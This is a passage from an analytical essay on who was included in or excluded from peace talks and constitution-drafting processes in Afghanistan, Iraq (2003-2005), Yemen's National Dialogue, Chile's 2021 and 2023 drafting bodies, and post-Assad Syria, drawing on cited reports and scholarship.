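Some of the evidence for the second cause comes from the losing side. Hamdullah Mohib, Ghani's national security adviser, said that Afghan leaders saw the Americans making a deal and rushed to make their own. General Sami Sadat said that the average soldier switched to survival mode. Both men had reason to blame Washington, but American officials also told SIGAR that the agreement had damaged morale. The effect of the exclusion is hard to separate from that of the withdrawal, which might have frightened soldiers just as much if Ghani had signed the agreement himself. Responsible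 Statecraft (2022) disputes SIGAR's emphasis, arguing that Kabul's legitimacy had been failing for years and that its exclusion was only the final straw.

A seat for the Afghan government would probably not have changed the American decision to leave. President Donald Trump announced in late 2018, early in the talks, that he would bring home about half of the 14,000 troops. If Khalilzad had insisted on including the government, the Taliban would probably have stayed away, and Trump could have withdrawn without an agreement. A separate SIGAR inquiry into the army's collapse found that two presidents' decision to withdraw had altered every later decision by all three parties.

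A seat at the talks might have improved the terms, since the Afghan government could have demanded a ceasefire in return for releasing Taliban prisoners. It might also have convinced Ghani that the Americans were serious, although General David Petraeus still detected "a degree of denial" in him in June 2021, after Biden had announced the withdrawal. The European proposal to delay the final signature was more promising, because it would have given the Taliban a reason to bargain with the government. But it could work only if the Taliban believed that American troops would stay until they bargained.

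### The UN's Doha meetings

Since the Taliban returned to power, the UN has convened its own meetings on Afghanistan in Doha. In May 2023 it invited foreign envoys but no Taliban. It invited the Taliban in February 2024, but they boycotted the meeting because the UN would not accept them as the only Afghan representatives. Afghan women and other members of civil society still met the envoys. The Taliban attended the next meeting, which opened on 30 June 2024, and obtained much of what they wanted. The UN kept women and civil society out of the main sessions and consulted them separately afterwards.

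A further two-day meeting began on 6 December 2026, with special representatives from around 30 countries and regional organisations, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *Doha meeting on Afghanistan brings together 30 countries, organisations* (2026). Ariana News' *UN to convene Afghanistan meeting with envoys from 30 countries in Doha* (2026) reported that an official from the Taliban's foreign ministry was invited to the Doha Forum, a separate conference on the same two days. Afghan women have no seat at a meeting of foreign envoys, even if the UN consults them alongside it. In 2020 Gailani, Habiba Sarabi and Fawzia Koofi negotiated with the Taliban as members of Kabul's team, but they lost those seats when the government fell. Afghan women also lack the leverage of the Taliban, who control the country and can threaten to stay away from meetings about it.

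## Iraq, 2003 to 2005

In March 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq and overthrew Saddam Hussein. Sunni Arabs, about a fifth of the population, had dominated the country's politics until then. Shia Arabs make up roughly 60% and Kurds, who live mainly in the north, about 20%, though nobody has accurate figures. In October 2005 Iraqis approved a new constitution that Shia and Kurdish leaders had largely written. Sunni Arabs voted overwhelmingly against it. Like the Taliban at Bonn, they had lost power in an American invasion and had almost no part in designing the new state, but their own leaders' decisions were some of the reasons they had so little say.

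### Seventeen seats out of 275

In May 2003 Paul Bremer, the American who ran the occupation, outlawed Saddam's Baath Party and barred its senior members from public employment. Crisis Group's *Unmaking Iraq* (2005) criticized this policy, called de-Baathification, because it excluded people for their party membership rather than their past conduct. The interim constitution of March 2004 extended de-Baathification to constitution-making by barring former Baathists above a certain rank from the assembly that would write the permanent constitution, unless they obtained an exemption. Many Sunnis saw the policy as retaliation against them, according to *Exclusion and Violence in Post-2003 Iraq* (Kuoti 2016). It kept some Sunni leaders from standing for the assembly, but the rest were free to do so. Since 2024, Syria and Bangladesh have also had to decide whether to exclude a fallen ruler's supporters.

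The Americans had not wanted Iraqis to elect the constitution's drafters. They first planned to appoint a committee, and then to choose drafters through caucuses whose members they would indirectly appoint. Morrow, in *Deconstituting Mesopotamia*, attributes their opposition to an election to a fear that elected drafters would be Islamist and friendly to Iran. Grand Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, the leading Shia cleric, defeated both plans by issuing a religious ruling that the Iraqi people must elect the drafters.

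Sistani's demand was democratic, and he later encouraged Shia politicians to bring Sunni Arabs into the drafting. But his demand made seats depend on votes, which was a problem for any group that would not or could not vote. Dissent's *The benefits and pitfalls of constitution-making in Iraq* (2004) had warned that neither Sistani nor the Governing Council, a body of Iraqis the Americans had appointed, had an immediate interest in bargaining with anyone else.

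In November 2004 many Sunni leaders announced that they would boycott the January 2005 election because it would take place under occupation. The more moderate Iraqi Islamic Party pulled out in December, after an American offensive against the mainly Sunni town of Fallujah. Humam Hamoudi, the Shia politician who later chaired the drafting committee, insists in *My perceptions on the Iraqi constitutional process* that Sunni leaders made a political decision to stay out despite many appeals. Sistani had invited the Islamic Party to join a broad, non-sectarian alliance.

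Humam Hamoudi is right about the leaders, but their voters had less choice. Insurgents ran a campaign of violent intimidation against Sunni Arabs who might vote, and nobody knows how many stayed home out of fear rather than conviction.

The electoral system made the effect of low turnout much worse. On the advice of UN officials, Iraq voted as a single national constituency with proportional representation. This was easy to administer, and it was supposed to make candidates appeal to voters of every sect. By Kuoti's figure, a party needed about 31,000 votes for each seat. If 310,000 people voted in a province, their votes were worth ten seats, but if only 31,000 voted, they were worth one. If each province had been given a fixed number of seats, the province would have had ten members either way.

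In January 2005, Sunni Arabs won 17 of the 275 seats, none on an explicitly Sunni ticket. The main Kurdish list won 75, although the Kurdish electorate was about the same size as the Sunni Arab one, and the main Shia alliance won an absolute majority of 140. In December 2005, when Iraq voted by province, Sunni Arabs won 55 seats, a fifth of the total. Voting by province was not the only reason for the increase, because most Sunni parties also took part that time. If Iraq had voted by province in January, Anbar's members would have been elected by the few people there who dared to vote, and would have had a weak claim to speak for the province.

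Sunni politicians had asked for a postponement. The American government considered the idea but kept to the date.

### A month on the committee

Several Sunni leaders had said before the election that they were willing to discuss the constitution afterwards, and Shia and Kurdish leaders welcomed this. In February, a meeting of Iraqi lawyers and political advisers from all sides recommended adding people from outside the assembly to any drafting committee, but this did not happen until July. Most of the dates below come from Morrow (2005), in *Iraq's Constitutional Process II*.

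| Date in 2005 | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 January | Iraqis elect the National Assembly |
| 28 April | The parties finish negotiating over a cabinet |
| 10 May | The assembly forms a drafting committee of 55 |
| 23 May | Humam Hamoudi becomes its chairman |
| 16 June | The committee's leaders agree to add Sunni Arabs |
| 8 July | Fifteen unelected Sunni members attend for the first time |
| 19 July | Gunmen kill one of the fifteen, and others suspend their membership |
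| 25 July | The Sunni members return |
| 1 August | The last day for requesting a six-month extension passes |
| 8 August | Party leaders take over the negotiations in private |
| 15 August | The deadline arrives, and the assembly allows another week |
| 28 August | The assembly receives a draft that the Sunni members reject |
| 15 October | Iraqis vote in the referendum |

When the fifteen saw the draft on 13 July, the existing members had already agreed on almost everything except the powers of the central and regional governments. Mijbil Issa, the member who was killed, told Crisis Group half an hour before his death that his Shia and Kurdish colleagues "thought that we would come and sign the papers."

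Sources disagree about whether the fifteen could vote. Crisis Group calls them full voting members, while Morrow reports that they had no formal vote because nobody had elected them. The committee tried to make the question irrelevant by requiring consensus for every decision. Nicholas Haysom, the South African lawyer who led the UN's constitutional team, had developed this rule after taking part in his own country's negotiations. But the rule protected the Sunni members only inside the committee. In July Humam Hamoudi told Crisis Group that the assembly would be "the final judge", and Sunni Arabs had 17 seats there.

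Some critics thought the wrong Sunnis had joined. The defence minister, himself a Sunni Arab, said the fifteen represented Baathist ideology rather than Sunni interests. Crisis Group disagreed, arguing that the talks stalled because the fifteen were fairly representative of their community and sensitive to its concerns. Nobody had elected the fifteen, so the best evidence of support for them, though weak, is that their selection caused no public outcry.

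On 8 August the negotiations moved to the homes and offices of party leaders, and sometimes to the American embassy. The core group consisted of two Shia leaders, Abdul Aziz al-Hakim and the prime minister, Ibrahim al-Jaafari, and two Kurds, Jalal Talabani and Massoud Barzani. Committee members called it "the kitchen". Zalmay Khalilzad, the American ambassador and former envoy to Afghanistan, was almost always present. The Sunni members had no right to attend, and the core group mostly brought them in after agreeing among themselves. None of the nine women on the committee took part in the leaders' meetings.

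Sunni Arabs had boycotted the January election, but in August, after they had accepted seats, the other parties excluded them by moving the decisions elsewhere.

The public had even less influence. Officials sent out a questionnaire and eventually counted more than 400,000 submissions, but none reached the committee before the leaders took over. Of the roughly 150,000 received by 15 August, only about 10,000 came from Sunni Arab areas, all from Fallujah.

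### The August deadline

Much of this haste was avoidable. The interim constitution set a deadline of 15 August for the draft, but it let the assembly request six more months if it did so by 1 August. South Africa, by contrast, had spent more than two years writing its final constitution after adopting an interim one.

Many of the negotiators wanted an extension. Humam Hamoudi told his committee on 31 July that he would like to continue until 15 September. Senior Kurdish negotiators agreed, although haste favoured the Kurds, who were the best prepared. The United States objected. Its defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said "We don't want any delays", and Khalilzad met the party leaders to press them not to extend. Iraqi politicians depended on the Americans for their security, and Morrow considers American pressure the main reason the assembly did not use its option to extend. Crisis Group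 adds that some Iraqi leaders also wanted to keep to the timetable.

American officials argued that delay would mean losing momentum, and that an elected government with public support was the best way to fight the insurgency. They also had domestic reasons to avoid delay. Pressure to bring troops home was growing, and the army had planned a large troop rotation around the elections due in December. The officials' argument depended on Sunni Arabs supporting a government elected under a constitution they had rejected, which was unlikely.

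The assembly still missed the deadline, receiving the draft thirteen days late, and the extensions after 22 August had no clear legal basis. Under the interim constitution, missing the deadline should have dissolved the assembly and led to new elections. Some Shia and Kurdish negotiators suspected that the Sunni members were stalling to force those elections. The suspicion was plausible, because a new election was the Sunnis' best chance of gaining seats. It also gave the Shia and Kurdish negotiators an excuse to settle matters without the Sunnis.

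On 10 August Haysom circulated a compromise plan that would have limited the powers of the regions and put oil under joint federal and regional management. The Kurdish and Shia negotiators accepted it at once, according to Morrow, who thinks it might have been minimally acceptable to Sunni Arabs. The American embassy rejected the plan because it did not put Baghdad in charge of oil, and the UN withdrew it. The final constitution gave Baghdad less control over oil than the embassy wanted.

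Once the Shia and Kurdish leaders had a deal, the Americans pressed them to make concessions to the Sunnis. President George W. Bush telephoned Hakim on 25 August. Morrow saw no softening as a result. The law professor Haider Hamoudi (2011), in *Notes in Defense of the Iraq Constitution*, credits the call with one concession, which required parliament to pass a law before any more provinces could form regions. This was not enough for the Sunni members, and none of the fifteen endorsed the draft.

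### One province short

Under the interim constitution, the draft would fail if most voters nationwide rejected it, or if two-thirds of the voters in any three of the eighteen provinces did. Kurdish leaders had obtained the three-province veto in 2004 to protect their autonomy, since Kurds dominated three provinces. By the summer of 2005, Kurdish leaders were among the main authors of the draft, and the veto was more useful to Sunni Arabs, who were thought to be a majority in Anbar, Salahaddin and Nineveh.

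In early October the assembly tried to raise the threshold for a veto from two-thirds of those voting to two-thirds of registered voters. The change would have made a veto nearly impossible wherever turnout was low, and the assembly reversed it within days after the UN objected.

More than 78% of voters nationwide approved the constitution. The provincial results were much closer to defeating it.

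| Province | Voted no | Compared with the two-thirds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anbar | 96.96% | 30 points above |
| Salahaddin | 81.75% | 15 points above |
| Nineveh | 55.01% | 12 points below |
| Diyala | 48.73% | 18 points below |

The constitution therefore survived because of Nineveh, where a majority voted against it, but less than the two-thirds needed. For the veto to succeed, about a quarter of the province's yes voters would have had to vote no, or opponents would have had to bring out new voters equal to about 35% of those who voted. Neither would have been easy in a province with a large Kurdish population, so the result was less close in votes than in the number of provinces. Anbar's huge majority against the constitution could not make up the shortfall, because each province was counted separately.

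A successful veto would have dissolved the assembly and led to a new election by 15 December, and the new assembly would have started a new draft. Sunni Arabs could then have won the full share of drafters they had missed by boycotting the January election. In September, Crisis Group had predicted that the constitution would probably pass despite overwhelming Sunni opposition, and had said this might be the worst possible outcome.

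### The review that changed nothing

Three days before the referendum, Khalilzad brokered a deal between Shia leaders and the Iraqi Islamic Party. The party would support the constitution, and in return the next parliament would review it. *Weak Viability* (Morrow 2006) reproduces the text of this promise, Article 142. A committee representing the "principal components of the Iraqi society" would recommend amendments within four months. Parliament could then approve them as a package by an absolute majority, and voters would decide in another referendum.

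Only one Sunni party had agreed to the deal, and others kept campaigning for a no vote. The amendments would face the same three-province veto as the constitution, so the Kurds could block any reduction in their region's powers. The Kurds and their Shia partners also had little reason to renegotiate a text they had just secured.

The review committee did not start meeting until November 2006, according to PBS (2007). In May 2007 it gave parliament a provisional list of changes, including one that would have required Baghdad to distribute existing oil wealth among the provinces by population. This mattered to Sunni Arabs, whose provinces had little developed oil. Hamoudi and Mallat reported in *Iraq at a crossroads* (November 2009) that the committee had nearly finished its work. But parliament could use the special procedure only during its first term, which ended in 2010, and no amendment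 had reached the voters by then.

### Whether the process strengthened the insurgency

Morrow argues that the drafting process "probably amplified" the Sunni Arab insurgency and made civil war more likely. He was well placed to judge the negotiations because he worked in Baghdad that summer for the United States Institute of Peace. But he was not neutral about the timetable, since the institute's consultants had advised Humam Hamoudi on how to extend it.

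Morrow claims only that the constitutional process made an existing insurgency worse, so the fact that the insurgency came first doesn't refute him. It was already strong by the end of 2004, before drafting of the permanent constitution began, and in August 2005 insurgents were carrying out about 70 attacks a day. Some of them opposed any Sunni participation, and more seats would not have satisfied them. They were probably the people who killed Issa for joining the committee.

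Sunni Arab negotiators rejected the draft constitution because of its content. It allowed provinces to combine into powerful regions, and Hakim's party wanted one made up of as many as nine mainly Shia provinces in the oil-rich south. Sunni Arabs feared that this would break up the country and leave them with a landlocked centre and few resources. They also objected to wording that weakened Iraq's Arab identity and to the ban on the "Saddamist Baath", which they feared officials would use against Sunnis generally. Morrow concedes that the gap over federalism might have been impossible to close "even with all the time in the world".

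He replies that Sunni views were becoming more moderate until the committee lost its role. Sunni negotiators had come to accept an autonomous Kurdistan within its existing borders and some decentralisation to the other provinces. They firmly rejected regional federalism only after 8 August. Many ordinary Sunnis also misunderstood the proposal. In UN interviews that July, nearly all the Sunni Arabs questioned thought federalism would lead to a divided Iraq or civil war. Many Shia had similar fears a year earlier but changed their minds after months of debate. Six more months might have produced the same change among Sunnis, although they also had a real reason to fear a southern region, since they would have been poorer if the south had kept most of its oil.

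Events after the referendum do not clearly support Morrow. Sunni Arabs voted in large numbers in December 2005 and gained a proper share of seats, but the violence still grew. Sectarian killing rose sharply after bombers destroyed the golden dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra in February 2006. Iraq Body Count, a project that tallies reported deaths, recorded more than 25,000 civilian deaths in each of 2006 and 2007. By 2010 the annual figure had fallen to about 4,000. The constitution had not changed, so its text alone cannot explain both the rise and the fall. The fall is better explained by American reinforcements and by many Sunni tribes turning against al-Qaeda.

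In 2006 Morrow had made the weaker claim that the process was at least a lost opportunity to reduce the drift towards sectarian violence. This is easier to defend, because Sunni politicians had risked their lives to take part and the leaders' meetings left them with nothing to show for it. No one knows how many people took up arms as a result.

### Haider Hamoudi's defence, and what came later

Haider Hamoudi accepts that the constitution did not begin as a consensus but argues that its vague wording allowed it to become one. For example, the text does not clearly give the central government power to tax, and an adviser to the Kurds said the government had none. Parliament amended a tax law anyway, and nobody seriously objected. The feared southern region never appeared. In Basra, the province thought most sympathetic to the idea, supporters could not collect signatures from the 10% of voters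 needed for a referendum. By 2010 Sunni leaders were accusing their rivals of violating the constitution, which suggests they had come to see it as theirs too.

In his later book, *Negotiating in Civil Conflict*, Hamoudi adds that forcing a decision on the most divisive questions in 2005 would almost certainly have imposed one group's views on the others. This is a good argument for vague wording, but not for leaving Sunni Arabs out of the drafting. He also had ties to the people he was defending. He is Humam Hamoudi's nephew and spent most of 2009 advising the review committee on behalf of the American embassy, according to Islamic Law Blog (2020).

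The consensus he described did not last. A list with broad Sunni support won the most seats in the 2010 election, but the Shia prime minister, Nouri al-Maliki, stayed in office. In 2011 the provincial councils of Salahaddin and Diyala asked to become regions under provisions that Sunni negotiators had rejected in 2005, and Maliki's government blocked them. Sunni protests began in late 2012, and a year later security forces cleared a protest camp in Anbar. In June 2014 Islamic State, a jihadist group that grew out of al-Qaeda in Iraq, captured Mosul, the capital of Nineveh. It held large parts of the Sunni provinces until 2017.

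Kuoti traces this violence to the exclusion of Sunni Arabs in 2004 and 2005. The provinces that rejected the constitution later fell to Islamic State, which gives his argument some weight. But he dates the Sunni elites' turn to violence to 2004, before the drafting began. Mosul did not fall until nine years after the referendum, and in those years Maliki's conduct and the war in Syria gave the jihadists new opportunities. If Maliki had let the Sunni provinces use the constitution they had opposed, Islamic State might have found less support there.

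The constitution is still in force in 2026, and Iraqis have elected six parliaments under it. It has survived a civil war and the loss of about a third of the country to Islamic State. Parts of it have never been carried out. The upper house of parliament has never met, and Kirkuk, a disputed, oil-rich province, has never held the vote on joining the Kurdistan region that was due by the end of 2007.

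## Broad membership that did not produce a settlement: Yemen and Chile

Sunni Arabs had too few seats in the assembly that wrote Iraq's constitution. Yemen and Chile included a broader range of groups, but neither country has a new constitution. Yemen held its conference in 2013, during a fragile transition from authoritarian rule, and was at war fourteen months after the conference closed. Chile began its process in 2021, as a stable democracy, and its voters rejected two drafts within sixteen months.

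### Who sat in Yemen's National Dialogue

Mass protests and fighting between factions of the regime in 2011 ended Ali Abdullah Saleh's three decades in power. The neighbouring Gulf monarchies arranged a deal under which he resigned in return for immunity. His deputy, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, became president in an election with no other candidate. Saleh's party, the General People's Congress (GPC), split the ministries equally with the main opposition parties.

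This arrangement left out two large movements. The Houthis, who come from the Zaydi Shia north, had fought six rounds of war against Saleh's government between 2004 and 2010. The Southern Movement, or Hiraak, wanted autonomy or independence for the south, which had been a separate country until 1990. Neither got ministries, but both got seats in the National Dialogue Conference, which met in Sanaa from March 2013 to January 2014 to agree on the basis of a new constitution.

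According to ReliefWeb, the UN envoy proposed how many seats each group should have, and a Yemeni preparatory committee approved the numbers. The figures below come from *Inclusive Political Settlements* (Paffenholz and Ross, 2016) and *Yemen's Southern Question* (International Crisis Group, 2013).

| Group | Seats | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent women, young people and civil society (40 each) | 120 | 21.2% |
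| GPC and its allies | 112 | 19.8% |
| Southern Movement | 85 | 15.0% |
| Chosen by President Hadi | 62 | 11.0% |
| Islah, an Islamist party | 50 | 8.8% |
| Yemeni Socialist Party | 37 | 6.5% |
| Houthis | 35 | 6.2% |
| Nasserites | 30 | 5.3% |
| Others | 34 | 6.0% |
| Total | 565 | |

Half of all delegates had to be southerners, 30% women and 20% young people, and one person could count towards all three quotas. About 10,000 people applied for the independent seats within two weeks. Ten members of the preparatory committee read the applications, looked for family names they recognised and telephoned contacts in the applicants' regions to ask about them. The political parties still got some of their supporters into the independent seats.

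A proposal passed if no more than 10% of delegates objected. Otherwise, it needed 75% in favour in a second vote. In the full conference, 57 objectors could force a second vote and 142 could defeat the proposal. Paffenholz and Ross describe the independents as a potential veto bloc, but their 120 seats were enough only to force a second vote. They also came from all over the country, had little time to prepare together and agreed on few issues. The Houthis, with 35 seats, would have needed allies even to force a second vote.

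### The empty southern seats

Most of the Southern Movement's leaders, including all those in exile, boycotted the dialogue, although diplomats had worked hard to persuade them to come. One activist told International Crisis Group that "we do not accept the existence of the Republic of Yemen". Activists like him wanted internationally supervised talks abroad between north and south on how to separate peacefully. But the government had failed to carry out a list of twenty measures meant to win southern trust, which made it hard for any southern leader to defend taking part.

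The organisers asked the movement to nominate delegates as if it were a party, although it had no agreed leadership. Hadi, a southerner himself, in effect chose the delegates. Those who came would accept less than immediate independence, and few had much influence with ordinary members. The conference met its quota of southerners but could not commit the south to anything. Foreign governments backing the transition thought one group should not hold up everyone else, an argument Joe Slovo had made in South Africa in 1993.

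Even these moderate delegates walked out for nearly three weeks in August 2013. They wanted a federation of two regions, north and south, followed by a referendum on the south's future. The GPC and Islah rejected both demands and wanted several regions.

### Twelve days to draw six regions

The conference reached its September deadline without agreeing on the structure of the state. It passed the question to a committee of eight northerners and eight southerners, which included one Houthi. In December the committee agreed on a federation but not on how many regions it should have. The full conference never voted on this compromise, according to MERIP's *Yemen's Imposed Federal Boundaries* (2015).

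On 21 January 2014, the day of the final session, gunmen killed Ahmed Sharaf al-Din, a law professor and Houthi delegate. The Houthis withdrew. The conference accepted a document with nearly 1,800 recommendations that day but had not yet decided the number of regions.

Hadi then appointed a committee of 22 people, with himself in the chair, to decide on the regions. Its report, Regions Committee (2014), records a first meeting on 29 January and a final decision on 10 February. "Most of the members" had agreed on six regions, four in the north and two in the south. The Houthi member refused to sign. According to the Atlantic Council's *Houthis, Socialists, Herak, Voice Opposition to Six-region Plan* (2014), a conference official told critics that the delegates had agreed to let Hadi's committee decide. MERIP maintains that the process broke the conference's rules. Even if the official was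 right, twelve days was very little time for the committee to decide how to divide the country.

The map put the Houthis' home province of Saada in a region called Azal, together with Amran, Dhamar and the province around Sanaa. Azal had no coast and few natural resources. Al-Jawf, which has oil and gas, went to one neighbouring region, and Hajja, on the Red Sea, went to another. The Houthis considered both provinces part of their sphere of influence. They rejected the plan because "it divides Yemen into poor and wealthy regions" (quoted in Lackner 2025, *From Local Governance to Constitution Building*).

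In its report, the committee had tried to anticipate this complaint by promising a fair formula for sharing revenue and allowing a review of the borders after one or more electoral terms. But the Houthis would have had to trust later governments to keep those promises, and Hadi had given the Houthis no seat on the 17-member commission that would write the constitution.

It is unclear whether any map would have satisfied them. Lackner writes that the Houthis and Saleh, by then cooperating against the transition, both opposed federalism. MERIP reports that the Houthis had repeatedly accepted a federation in principle, even one with six regions if a sound process produced it. Their delegate's agreement in December supports MERIP's account, although the Houthis gave up little by agreeing to a principle while the borders were undecided.

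### From the map to the war

The Houthis gained territory throughout the dialogue, and in September 2014 they took Sanaa with help from security forces loyal to Saleh. They then signed an agreement with Hadi under which a reformed supervisory body would review the regions. In January 2015, before the body had been reformed, Hadi sent it a draft constitution that kept the six regions. The Houthis kidnapped the official delivering the draft, Ahmed bin Mubarak, who had also been the Regions Committee's rapporteur. They took over the state's institutions, Hadi fled, and on 26 March a Saudi-led coalition began bombing.

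The conference's membership does not explain this war well. The southern leaders who stayed away left its worst gap, but the Houthis started the fighting, after taking part in the conference for ten months. The southern boycott would probably have caused a separate crisis later. International Crisis Group expected a constitutional referendum to provoke another boycott and probably violence.

The narrow last step is a better explanation. Paffenholz and Ross think the Houthis might have fared better if the conference had kept control of the map. But the conference had already failed to agree on one, and its size may have been part of the reason. *Process Lessons Learned in Yemen's National Dialogue* (Gaston 2014) quotes a delegate who said that some politicians would not negotiate seriously with "all these women and civil society around". If so, the broad membership helped push the hardest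 bargaining into small committees. Gaston recommends small committees for the hardest issues, provided the main parties to each dispute are on them. Hadi's committee had only one Houthi among its 22 members and could decide without that member's consent.

Armed power outside the conference probably mattered most. The organisers had fixed the Houthis' 35 seats beforehand, and by September 2014 that number bore little relation to their military strength. Saleh still had his party and loyal troops. Many Yemenis had also lost patience with a government that could not supply electricity while conference delegates drew allowances rumoured to be $125 to $200 a day. So the Houthis could probably have taken Sanaa even if they had liked the map. The map gave them a grievance that other Yemenis shared, and Hadi's decision to press ahead with it in January 2015 led to the final break.

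Yemen never adopted the draft constitution. A truce in 2022 greatly reduced the fighting, but by September 2026 a new round had killed hundreds of people and displaced tens of thousands (Magdy and Hatem, 2026). In late November an official of the Saudi-led coalition said the war could end "tomorrow" if the Houthis came to the negotiating table (Gulf Times, 2026). Southerners are still waiting for talks of their own, because the Southern Dialogue that Saudi Arabia had promised to host in Riyadh has been postponed indefinitely (Sana'a Center, 2026).

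### Chile's Convention of 2021

In October 2019 a rise in public transport fares set off huge protests in Chile. *Building a Ship in Troubled and Uncharted Waters* (2024) notes that the protesters were angry about many kinds of inequality, much of which did not come directly from the constitution. The main parties nevertheless offered to replace the constitution, which dated from Augusto Pinochet's military dictatorship. In a referendum a year later, 78% of voters supported replacing it.

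Chilean voters elected a Constitutional Convention of 155 members in May 2021. With 78 men and 77 women, it was the first in the world with gender parity by design, according to UNDP's *Chile's Constitutional Convention* (2021). Indigenous peoples had 17 reserved seats and elected their members on a separate ballot. The other seats went to 48 independents (most of them on the left), 37 members of the governing centre-right coalition, 28 from a list that included the Communist Party and 25 from another left-wing coalition, according to the Associated Press' *Chileans favored independents to draft a new constitution*.

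Each article needed a two-thirds majority, or 104 of the 155 votes, so 52 members could block it. The rule was meant to make the majority and the minority compromise, but the right had only 37 members, 15 too few to block an article alone. Even a three-quarters rule would not have given it a veto, because an article would then have needed 117 votes and the other groups had 118.

The right could still have blocked articles with help from the more moderate left-wing coalition, whose 25 members would have been more than enough. But the moderates mostly bargained with the groups to their left. Daniel Stingo, a left-wing member, announced that "those of us who are not of the right" would set the big agreements. The majority did not need the right's votes and made little effort to win them.

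The Convention's draft declared Chile a plurinational state, recognising Indigenous peoples as nations within it. It also replaced the Senate and added a long list of social rights. On 4 September 2022, about 62% of voters rejected it. In an interview with Gardels in *Lessons From Chile*, Ricardo Lagos, a centre-left former president, called the draft "a partisan document".

### The Council of 2023

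The party leaders tried again and changed almost everything that critics had blamed. The parties agreed on twelve principles in advance, much as South Africa's negotiators had agreed on theirs in 1993. Congress appointed 24 experts to write a first draft and a committee of 14 to settle disputes about it. A much smaller elected Constitutional Council then revised the experts' text. Independents could no longer run on lists of their own, and voting was compulsory.

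The May 2023 election reversed the political balance. The far-right Republican Party won 23 seats, the traditional right won 11, the left won 16, and one went to an Indigenous member. A separate centre-left list got 9% of the vote and a populist party got 5.4%, but neither won a seat, according to *Chile's far-right becomes main political force following Constitutional Council elections*. The Council therefore had almost nobody from the centre.

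| | Convention, 2021 | Council, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Members elected | 155 | 51 |
| Votes needed to pass an article | 104 (two-thirds) | 31 (three-fifths) |
| Votes needed to block one | 52 | 21 |
| Seats held by the minority | 37 (the right) | 17 (the left and the Indigenous member) |
| Minority's shortfall | 15 | 4 |

Lowering the threshold from two-thirds to three-fifths did not change who could pass an article after the election, because the right had won 34 of the 51 seats, exactly two-thirds.

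Parties of the left and right had nominated the experts, who broadly agreed on their draft. The Council's majority rewrote it to be more conservative, with changes such as stronger protection for the unborn and a tax exemption for family homes. On 17 December 2023, about 56% of voters rejected this draft too.

### Why voters rejected both drafts

Chileans do not seem to have rejected the two drafts because they wanted to keep the old constitution. Surveys between 2013 and 2019 consistently found that more than 60% wanted a new one, and polls in 2023 found that 58% did in August and 64% in November, weeks before the second rejection. These polls are limited evidence, because it is easier to favour a new constitution in general than to accept a particular one. In surveys and focus groups, people complained about the members' conduct and failure to agree. *Chile's Failed Constitution* (2023)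 describes a similar loss of trust during the Convention's work and argues that the Convention's draft was too radical for most Chileans.

The change in turnout is another explanation for the 2022 result. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected the Convention in May 2021 and compulsory when they voted on its draft sixteen months later. About 6.5 million people voted in the election, while some 7.9 million voted against the draft. The Convention's members had good reason to think they had won a mandate, but fewer than half of eligible voters had taken part in the election. A change in turnout cannot explain the second rejection, since voting was compulsory both for the Council's election and for the referendum on its draft.

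Other explanations also fit only one of the two votes. *How not to write a constitution* (2023) partly attributes the first failure to independents' control of the Convention, but party politicians dominated the Council. Support for the 2022 draft closely followed support for President Gabriel Boric, who favoured it, yet in 2023 voters rejected a text written by his opponents.

Both bodies had a majority that could pass a text without the other side, but the text then needed the approval of more than half of voters. Members may have taken their election victories as proof that they spoke for the public. A rule that gave the minority a veto might have produced a more acceptable draft, or no draft. The experts' agreement in 2023 is modest evidence that a compromise was possible, although the experts did not have to answer to voters.

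Chile's 1980 constitution, with many amendments, is still in force. In August 2022, weeks before voters rejected the first draft of a replacement, Congress lowered the majority required to amend it to four-sevenths. Boric ruled out a third attempt at replacing it during his term. His successor, Republican Party founder José Antonio Kast, took office in March 2026 and had opposed replacing the constitution from the start.

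Chile's referendums gave the losing side in each drafting body another chance to contest the draft, as the state conventions of 1788 had done for opponents of the American Constitution. The right campaigned against the 2022 draft, the left campaigned against the 2023 draft, and both won without violence. Yemen's transition plan also included a referendum, but the Houthis had little reason to wait for it. Their support was concentrated in the north, so they could easily have lost a national vote on the six regions, and they had enough armed men to stop the draft before the vote.

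## Syria and Bangladesh since 2024

The conveners in Yemen and Chile tried to include almost every group that mattered, whereas the new governments of Syria and Bangladesh chose to exclude some. Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, fled on 5 August 2024 after a student-led uprising. Bashar al-Assad, the president of Syria, fled that December when rebels took Damascus. Their successors promised new rules made with wide participation, but refused to let the fallen ruler's organisation help write them. By December 2026 neither country had adopted a new constitution, so it is too early to say how long the results will last.

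### Two days' notice in Damascus

Rebel commanders made the first decisions about Syria's future at a meeting in the presidential palace on 29 January 2025. They named Ahmed al-Sharaa interim president. He led Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group at the head of the offensive against Assad. The commanders also abolished the constitution and dissolved the parliament, the army and Assad's Baath Party. Two important forces were absent: the Kurdish-led Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), who held the northeast, and the armed groups of Suwayda, a southern province where most people are Druze, a religious minority.

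Syria's National Dialogue Conference was meant to give civilians a say. The committee that prepared it consisted largely of people affiliated with HTS, according to CIHRS, a human rights organisation. The committee held meetings across the provinces with about 4,000 people. On Sunday 23 February, it announced that invitations would go out that day for a conference on Tuesday, according to Rudaw's *Syria’s National Dialogue Conference to kick off Tuesday* (2025). About 600 people came. Some invitees declined because they thought the short notice showed a lack of seriousness.

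The committee excluded armed groups that refused to dissolve and join the new army, chiefly the SDF, and people affiliated with Assad's government. Its spokesman, Hassan al-Daghim, said in The National's *Talks on Syria's new constitution 'will exclude armed groups'* (2025), "Whoever does not lay down his arms … will have no role." He said that Kurds would still take part as Syrians. Naharnet's *Syria's national dialogue conference is in flux amid pressure for political transition* reports that he also defended the January commanders' meeting, telling the Associated Press that its decisions on security could not wait for an inclusive process.

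Disarmament was thus an entry condition, and critics objected that the organisers applied it unequally. ReliefWeb's *Syria Update #20* (2025) points out that the organisers did not make similar demands of other armed groups. Those groups had agreed in January to dissolve, which the organisers could cite in their defence, but in February the UN envoy found that many still acted with some autonomy and seemed to have their own income. The organisers had accepted a promise from their allies but expected the SDF to complete a merger whose terms the two sides were still negotiating.

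Jones (2025) reported in *Syrian conference seeks way forward after Assad ouster* that thirty-five parties from the Kurdish-run northeast called conferences with token representation "meaningless, worthless". Kurdish leaders also announced a boycott, but the SDF and the Kurdish administration had not been invited, so their absence is better described as exclusion.

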